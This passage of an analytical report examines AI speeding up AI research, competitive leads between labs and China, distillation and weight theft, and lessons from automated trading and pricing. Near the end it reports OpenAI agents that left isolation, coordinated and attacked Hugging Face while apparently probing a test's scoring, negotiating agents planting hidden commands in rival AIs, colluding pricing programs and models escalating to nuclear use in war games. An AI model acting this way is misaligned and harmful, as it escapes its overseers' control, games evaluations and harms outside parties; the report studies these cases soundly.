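METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without that help, instead of twice its old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

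Some critics quoted by Hyperdimensional object that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company can also use chips to run experiments and AI agents that do research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If Anthropic did something similar, AI's contribution would be real, but part of it would depend on buying more chips every year. By Cunningham and colleagues' definition, such an acceleration is not self-sustaining.

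To double the pace of progress, AI probably has to increase research effort by much more than a factor of two. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives two reasons: AI assistance does not directly supply more chips or data, and additional research brings diminishing returns. Under the equation at the start of this section, doubling the growth rate takes about 3.2 times the research effort if λ is 0.6, four times if λ is 0.5, and more than seven times if λ is 0.35. If λ is 0.5, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and the twofold gain that METR measured could therefore both be roughly right.

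Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That may depend on how the speed-up is measured, because excluding the part that METR does not attribute to AI leaves somewhat less than a twofold speed-up.

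A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. The rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that even a loop well below the threshold for sustaining itself could make progress 2.3 times as fast while outside inputs keep growing. A self-sustaining loop would make the line on METR's chart keep getting steeper, even if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. One bend in October 2025, followed by about a year at the new slope, could come from either kind of loop.

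Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reported that METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the following year. METR also warned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training entirely on its own. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether compute for experiments is one of them.

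Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out fairly cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 10%, 60% and 100%, for example, more AI researchers would be of little use without more chips. A better but more expensive test would give randomly chosen teams different amounts of AI labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to running AI, because they found no public data on this.

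## Whether rivals can catch up

AI that speeds up research gives its developer a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot soon match it. Analysts usually measure a lead as the number of months since the leader's models reached the test scores that the follower's models reach today. A lead of a given length matters more when progress is fast, as with the four-month lead discussed earlier. Outsiders can measure leads only for models that companies have released.

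### Leads among American companies

The leading American companies are so close that a single release can change their order. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, after more than seven months without a new model above its smaller Flash range. The model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models across several tests. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model.

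Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points on a new version of the index (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was one point behind, and GPT-6 Astra was two behind (Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). At first, only selected users had access to Carbon. Google opened it to the public on 10 November, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

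OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November. The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third, with 61 points. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertises "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. The independent tests broadly support this: Neon scored one point more than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Google therefore ended November with a better and cheaper model than it had in October, but ranked lower.

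Other evaluators rank the same models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and recursive self-improvement, although they found it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two on Epoch AI's index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

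The leader can also differ by field. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Most AI research is software work, so Anthropic may have had the more useful lead even though OpenAI was ahead overall.

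### Leads over China and over open-weight models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other estimates of the lead over China are similar. Epoch finds an average of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts it at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Chan testified to a congressional committee in April that the lag was several months or more.

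Some of these estimates probably rely on the same test scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch also measures the gap from public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently shown its models behind.

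The third comparison is between closed and open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and run. In October 2026, the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

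The open-weight gap overlaps with the Chinese one because, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released as a closed model in November, is one exception. Countries and companies that will never build a frontier model have to wait roughly the length of this gap before they can run something comparable without a supplier who could cut them off. Defenders have roughly the same amount of time to prepare before a new hacking ability is available to everyone.

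### What the gap would be without copying

A gap of seven months is surprisingly small given the difference in computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, it calculates that this difference alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, the institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that, 6.5 months, by training on the outputs of American models. Chhabra thinks the lead would be about 18 months without this copying, but Anthropic has an interest in the issue because it sells models that others copy and wants the government to stop them.

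The 13-month figure can also be used to estimate roughly how much time an advantage in compute is worth. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one instead of 16 to one, which by the same reasoning would be worth about ten months.

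tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs, espionage and returning researchers. The second part could shrink if the United States closed off these channels, or if there were less to copy.

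### How advances reach rivals

Published research is the oldest way for ideas to spread between rivals. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Leaders also learn from followers. ChinaTalk notes that American companies have benefited from Chinese ideas for using chips efficiently, though it argues that far more innovations come from the United States. Automation would make published research more useful to followers, because AI agents could quickly test the ideas in hundreds of papers. But a company that thinks a small discovery could speed up all its later research has less reason to publish it, so followers would probably learn less from published research overall.

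Hiring a rival's researchers gives a company access to unpublished knowledge, including which promising ideas failed. In 2025, Meta staffed a new superintelligence laboratory partly with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hiring alone did not put Meta ahead, as its Muse Wonder model was still nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026. Companies would probably learn less through hiring if AI did most of the research, because much of the know-how would be in models, code and records that an employee cannot take to a new job, and fewer people might understand the whole process. Until then, each researcher who can direct hundreds of AI agents becomes more valuable to a rival.

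Training on a rival's outputs is called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions or tasks, records what it does, and trains its own model to respond similarly. This is cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had used about 16 million exchanges in this way. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, which focused on coding by AI agents. ChinaTalk reports that a campaign by Alibaba, described in September, involved 151 million exchanges.

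American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers obtain 90–99% less data because of this and other measures, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

It is hard to stop rivals from copying a coding agent's abilities. When an agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action, even if the reasoning is hidden. A rival can then train its own model on the attempts that pass the tests, which is a form of distillation. Models that code well can also help with AI research, so automating that research would make distillation more valuable as long as companies sell their best agents. If companies stopped selling them, rivals could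 no longer copy them this way.

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the finished model at once. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Because Meta was already sharing the weights with outsiders, the leak is weak evidence of how easily a spy could steal a closely guarded model. Protecting its weights is one reason Anthropic has given for delaying its next model. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters to make its designs harder to steal, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

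Automated research would make a model's weights much more attractive to steal, because the thief would get an AI researcher along with the product. However, a thief with a sixteenth of the victim's chips could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. The theft would close the software gap for a while, but the victim could then pull ahead again unless the thief kept stealing.

Finally, a follower can wait for a known result to become cheaper to reproduce. At the yearly rates that Genewein and colleagues give for better algorithms and cheaper hardware, a training run that cost the leader $100 million would cost about $47 million after six months and $22 million after a year. Data and practice tasks become cheaper too. ChinaTalk says suppliers often charge leading companies a premium for new training material and sell it to others for much less months later.

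If automation speeds up the search for better algorithms and followers learn of those algorithms, the cost of reproducing any particular result will fall faster. But the leader will also improve faster, so a follower could copy last year's best model for almost nothing and still be further behind in capability than before.

### What could make a lead last

Compute is the hardest advantage to copy, and automation should make it more important. Today, a company with plenty of chips but few good researchers has to hire more researchers before it can use the chips well. Parrack argues that once AI can do the research, chips can run both the AI researchers and their experiments, along with more AI workers for the rest of the economy and the military.

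An advantage in chips produces a smaller advantage in research speed. Under the equation in the previous section, if λ is 0.5, nine times the research effort makes software improve three times as fast from the same starting point. That is still a large advantage, and it would widen the gap unless spillover closed it again.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the country's compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project, and with λ at 0.5 each would progress 1.5 times as fast. Rivalry might make the companies work harder, but it would also make them repeat one another's experiments.

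Revenue can help a leader keep its advantage in chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. A government could make up the difference with subsidies, but subsidies alone would not let companies buy chips that sellers are banned from selling them.

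The United States uses export controls to preserve its advantage in chips, restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's output could grow faster.

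Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that export controls and curbs on distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a close race. Both policies would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting Anthropic, since Chinese developers do seem to be short of chips.

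Chinese companies can get around the controls in at least two ways, through smuggling and by using American chips in foreign data centres. The controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry, so they may work better over the next few years than over the next 20. By the rough measure of three months per doubling, a failure of the controls that doubled China's compute would shorten the United States' lead by about three months. Automation could reduce the lead further, because each extra chip could also run more automated researchers.

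A shortage of chips might instead force Chinese developers to become more efficient. DeepSeek claimed to have spent $6 million training a model that rivalled the best American ones, when American companies were spending tens of millions. ChinaTalk doubts that scarcity gives China an overall advantage in software, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and so have more chances to find improvements.

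A leader can also keep its best research models for its own use. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, most of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. Companies already do this for limited periods, as Anthropic did with three of the models METR assessed.

Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival needs another seven months to match it by studying the released version. The rival is then 13 months behind the company's best internal model, although public tests show a gap of seven. While a company kept its models private, rivals could not train on their outputs (distillation), but they could still steal its models or research, or hire its staff.

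A company that holds back its best model loses revenue it may need to buy more chips. Customers can go to a competitor whose public model is better, and Google's four releases in seven weeks suggest that the pressure to sell has become strong. Holding back would be easier for a company that could still compete with the version it sold or could do without the sales, and for a government project, which would not need customers.

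### When improvements pass between developers

Spillover reduces a leader's advantage, but it may also speed up the whole field. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models both effects. For a single developer, he defines a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an infectious disease:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

- *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further research.
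- *χ* (chi) is the share of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- *σ* (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves.

Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if the number is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1. A number above 1 is close to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. In the basic model, more chips or staff speed everything up but do not change whether a developer's number is above or below 1.

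With several developers, the model also needs a number for how much of each developer's improvement reaches each of the others. Suppose A and B each have an internal number of 0.8, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone, and 0.3 of each developer's improvement reaches the other. In a simplified version of the model, an improvement of 1 at A becomes 0.8 at A and 0.3 at B after one cycle, for a total of 1.1. The total is 1.21 after the second cycle and keeps growing by 10% per cycle, so the two developers sustain an acceleration together.

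Burtsev summarizes the whole network with the spectral radius of a table of these values, the factor by which improvements eventually grow or shrink each cycle. In the example, it is 1.1. If A's improvements reached B but none came back, it would be 0.8 and the improvements would eventually fade. One-way copying from American to Chinese companies could therefore narrow the gap without causing this joint acceleration.

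Burtsev compares three hypothetical forms of competition. The table gives the time from 2026 until the first developer reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, and then superintelligence.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort compared with the reference case | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before an improvement helps research | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
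| Time to AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Time to superintelligence | 16.5 years | 12.6 years | 13.4 years |
| Time between the two | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |

In the closed case, most gains stay inside the company that made them. The leading laboratory has an internal number of exactly 1, its two rivals have numbers below 1, and the gaps between them gradually widen. In the open case, all three developers have internal numbers below 1, but they learn so much from one another that superintelligence arrives about four years earlier than in the closed case, despite 20% less research effort. Under global competition, where the network number is about 1.15, AGI arrives earliest because rivalry brings in more effort, but weaker and slower exchange between the blocs then delays the next step.

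The delay limits how quickly even a well-funded leader can benefit. In the model for a single developer, the reproduction number and the delay cap how fast a small additional gain can grow, regardless of research effort. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double. Halving the delay halves that minimum, so a company that quickly uses its new models for research could gain more than one that only buys more chips.

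Burtsev says the parameters are illustrative and the results are not forecasts. He places AGI halfway from today's capability to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way. He chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without any feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Nobody has measured how much improvement passes between real developers. The three cases also differ in effort, delay and exchange, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in timing comes from openness.

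Under the model, a leader that wants both safety and an advantage may face a trade-off. Blocking spillover could protect its lead and slow the whole field, whereas sharing could do the opposite. Amodei (2026) acknowledges a related problem for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks that a leading company can more easily persuade others to adopt its safety practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

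## What happens when AI systems already compete

In a few markets, institutions already let programs act without human approval, and these programs compete with one another all day. Most of them are much simpler than today's AI, but they still offer a test of two parts of the argument: that competitors come to put better machines ahead of everything else, and that people lose control when this happens.

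### Why trading firms keep buying speed

Stock trading is the oldest large example. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still arranged most trades, but computers now handle nearly all of them. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces these firms' need for speed to the way exchanges handle orders. An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, and processes new messages one at a time in the order they arrive. If a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00 and public news raises the share's value to £10.02, the firm sends a message to cancel the offer while its rivals send messages to buy at the old price. If a rival's message arrives first, the rival makes two pence a share at the firm's expense. Even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and owns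 the same equipment, the exchange still has to process one message first.

This gives each firm a reason to spend money even though the firms would be better off if none of them did. Suppose two equally fast firms split $100 million a year from such races, and a faster cable costs $30 million a year. A firm that buys the cable alone wins every race and makes $70 million, while the other makes nothing. So the other firm buys it too, and they split the prize again, but each now makes $20 million instead of $50 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and neither firm can escape it by giving up its cable, because it would then make nothing.

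Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a private cable that cost $300 million in 2010. Firms have since paid for microwave links, computers next to the exchanges and trading rules built directly into hardware. By 2021 they measured their races in millionths or even billionths of a second, down from thousandths about ten years earlier. According to *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a presentation of the same research, the race does not eliminate the opportunities firms compete for, and the value of those opportunities looks roughly constant.

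The programs that compete in these races need little intelligence. The opportunities are so obvious that capturing them depends mainly on speed, and a fixed rule such as "if the price rises in Chicago, buy in London" can be enough.

### What the races cost

Races between traders are hard to count because ordinary trading records show only the winner. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those about failed attempts, from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same moment and at least one failed.

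| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | About 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total prizes in UK shares | About £60 million a year |
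| Total prizes in shares worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, because the exchange's computers varied in speed. The worldwide total is an extrapolation from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. It leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, so the full cost of such races is probably higher.

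Investors pay for the races indirectly. A firm that risks losing money on its standing offers each time news arrives has to charge more for them. Aquilina and colleagues put the resulting cost at roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ordinary savers would hardly notice it, but it adds up for a pension fund.

Defenders of fast trading reply that it makes markets more efficient, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that computers have made trading cheaper overall. However, most of that improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Automation benefited investors a great deal, but later speed gains of a few millionths of a second mostly decided which firm collected a profit that was already available.

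### Taking away the reward for being first

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them all out together at a single price, which they call a frequent batch auction. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival would then gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000.

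The rest of the time, the rivals' orders arrive in the same batch and compete on price. If the share is worth £10.02, a bid of £10.00 will lose to a bid of £10.01, which will lose to a slightly higher one. Most of the gain therefore goes to the firm that made the original offer, if it has not already had time to cancel. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design that removed the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17% on the measure they use.

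No trader can make this change alone, because a firm that waited a tenth of a second on an ordinary exchange would lose. The exchange or its regulator has to change the rule for everyone, and Aquilina and colleagues point out that the fast firms and others that profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep the rule as it is. Competitors in these contests made speed their first priority because the rules gave the whole prize to whoever came first, however small the margin.

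### Six minutes in May

The most famous failure of automated trading happened on 6 May 2010. Staff of the two US market regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) includes the report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies and worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a very simple program, set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of this size had taken the fund more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

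The rule was dangerous because volume can rise without any new buyers. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program aims to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then push volume to 150,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program aims to sell 13,500. Something like this happened on 6 May. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, and the price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

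*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of individual accounts to see whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. The 16 accounts classified as high-frequency traders made up about 29% of the day's volume. They traded in response to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So programs that had worked well enough separately produced a crash that none of their owners wanted, and it did not require a malfunction or an aggressive new strategy.

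At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none until it reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. During the pause, the market worked much like the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues recommend. More buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover. Budish and colleagues later told the US futures regulator that batching would probably make small crashes of this kind less likely.

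Pauses had a different effect on trading in individual shares. Many firms' own systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could judge whether the prices were errors and whether exchanges would cancel the trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. While staff were deciding, so many firms withdrew that some shares had hardly any real buyers or sellers left, and many trades went through at absurd prices, from a penny or less up to $100,000. By about 3 p.m., firms had checked their data and resumed trading, and most prices had returned to normal.

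Pausing the whole futures exchange therefore calmed the market, whereas individual firms pausing separately briefly left it without buyers. People also corrected the worst results afterwards. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, told the US Senate that exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 shares and funds whose prices had fallen by over 60%.

Six weeks after the crash, exchanges began to halt trading in any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Regulators later added price bands outside which shares could not trade, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. They also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market, because the 1988 thresholds had been too high to stop trading during the crash. With these circuit breakers, people decide in advance when the programs have to stop.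 They regain time to think when prices move sharply, and trading stays fast on ordinary days because nobody has to approve individual trades.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Trading firms' programs competed so hard that they used up part of their owners' gains. Pricing programs can do the reverse and stop competing.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of AI that learns by trial and error. Each one keeps a table with a row for every situation, such as the prices that both firms charged last time, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry is an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the entry it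 has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α (alpha) sets how quickly the program learns, and δ (delta) sets how much future profit counts. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 12, the best next estimate is 100, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 95) = 100.7. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries a random one.

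The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. The programs consistently learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below the monopoly price. Nobody had told them to, and they could communicate only through their prices. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

High prices alone would not show that the programs had learned to collude, because a program that learns badly can also charge too much. Their response to a price cut is better evidence. When one program undercut the other, the other lowered its price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment makes undercutting less profitable than keeping the high price. If each firm makes 10 per round at the high price, a firm that undercuts might make 15 once and then 5 in each of the next three rounds, so it gains 5 at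 first and then loses 15.

This form of collusion would be hard to prosecute, since competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. Their prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its price every minute would need almost a year for 500,000 rounds, and its rivals, costs and customers would change in the meantime. More advanced programs may learn faster, and some companies could train them in simulations first. Learning programs are also spreading in finance, and *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether they could collude in trading.

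### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in a real market, German petrol retail, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain that such software has developed from programs that follow fixed rules into ones driven by AI.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. A station might also adopt the software because its local market was changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by the headquarters of each petrol brand, which affect whether a station adopts the software but depend less on conditions in its town.

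In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors report how much the software changed margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays:

- Where a station had local competitors, adoption raised margins by 9%.
- Where it had none, adoption had no such effect.
- Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

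A station that used to earn 10 cents a litre would earn 12.8 cents once both it and its only competitor had the software. This pattern fits software that weakens competition, because software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors and pairs in which only one station adopted it.

The researchers did not see the software's code, so they cannot tell whether the programs punished price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, or followed fixed rules that had much the same result. Still, the finding complicates the idea that AI systems will carry on their owners' rivalry. Two stations with the software may earn more because their programs have stopped competing on price, which leaves customers paying more.

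### Agents that bargain, and models in a crisis

Agents built on language models can handle far more situations than these programs. They can read an offer, argue about it and make threats. Researchers have begun to set them against one another, so far mostly in simulations.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as making a better offer. This gives businesses the same incentive to be fast that stock traders have, though speed should hardly matter here, since a person who wants a meal or a repair can wait a few seconds for all the offers. The bias may disappear in newer models, and requiring shopping agents to compare all the offers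 at once would also remove the advantage of speed.

People's instructions can still make a large difference. In a negotiation contest that Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT, participants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of a deal. Some participants had their agents try to manipulate the other side's AI with hidden commands, a tactic with no close equivalent in human bargaining. An institution may therefore need an AI that can resist attacks as well as negotiate skilfully.

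In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each round, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what to actually do, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was cautious and did badly in open-ended games, but it escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

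Twenty-one games between three models are too few to estimate how AI would behave in a real crisis. The models had no citizens to protect or advisers to consult, and their training data probably included many war stories. Stronger models had also replaced all three by the end of 2026. The effect of deadlines is perhaps the most useful result, because it suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may behave quite differently after a small change in the situation, so an official who relied on that test would be delegating to a system she did not understand.

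### Coordination that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. This was the largest known incident of AI agents acting together, and it did not arise from competition between institutions. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

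All the agents belonged to OpenAI, and nobody there had told them to cooperate or to attack Hugging Face. They were not defending OpenAI's interests against a rival, and their actions did OpenAI considerable harm. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the AI systems of two competing institutions would treat each other. It is more relevant to the assumption that an institution's AI will do only what the institution wants. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. In 2010, by contrast, the futures exchange's safeguard was triggered within minutes because someone had decided beforehand what should trigger it.

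### What carries over to companies and states

The trading race supports the claim that competitors may prioritize better machines even when this does little for them as a group. It is most relevant where a small advantage wins the whole prize. For example, an attacker who finds a software vulnerability an hour before the defender may get in, while a defender who finds it first can fix it. Much competition between AI companies is less extreme, since a customer may stay with the second-best model because it is cheaper or switching is a nuisance.

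Self-improvement could make the incentive stronger than it was in trading. A better model may help a developer build the next one, an advantage that trading firms did not get from faster cables. The trading race is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a leader in AI could get.

The evidence on control is mixed. Trading firms let programs make decisions in less than a second, and for several minutes in 2010 nobody could control their combined effect. But people had chosen what the programs were for, and within half an hour they had stopped many of them and corrected much of the damage. Nothing in these markets resembles the lasting loss of control predicted in the arguments about selection and disempowerment. Markets are a favourable case for human control, though, because the programs have narrow tasks and leave precise records, and the harm from their mistakes is mostly financial.

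Large companies share some of these protections. A government can order them to keep records, install circuit breakers or wait for approval, and it can punish a company that refuses. Companies also compete repeatedly in the same markets, so their AI systems could learn to keep prices high, as the German stations' software may have done. Cooperation between the systems would then be a greater risk to customers than conflict.

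No authority can halt both sides in a military crisis the way an exchange can halt trading, and no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards. A state that pauses alone takes a greater risk than a trader who withdraws from the market, because its adversary may attack in the meantime. Military systems are also less likely to learn restraint from repeated contact. The pricing programs needed a vast number of rounds in which each could see exactly what the other had done, while serious crises are rare and governments hide their moves. Cyber-defence is more like the markets, since attacks are frequent and seconds can matter, but a defender often does not know who attacked and so cannot tell whom to punish.

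## Whether competitors can slow down together

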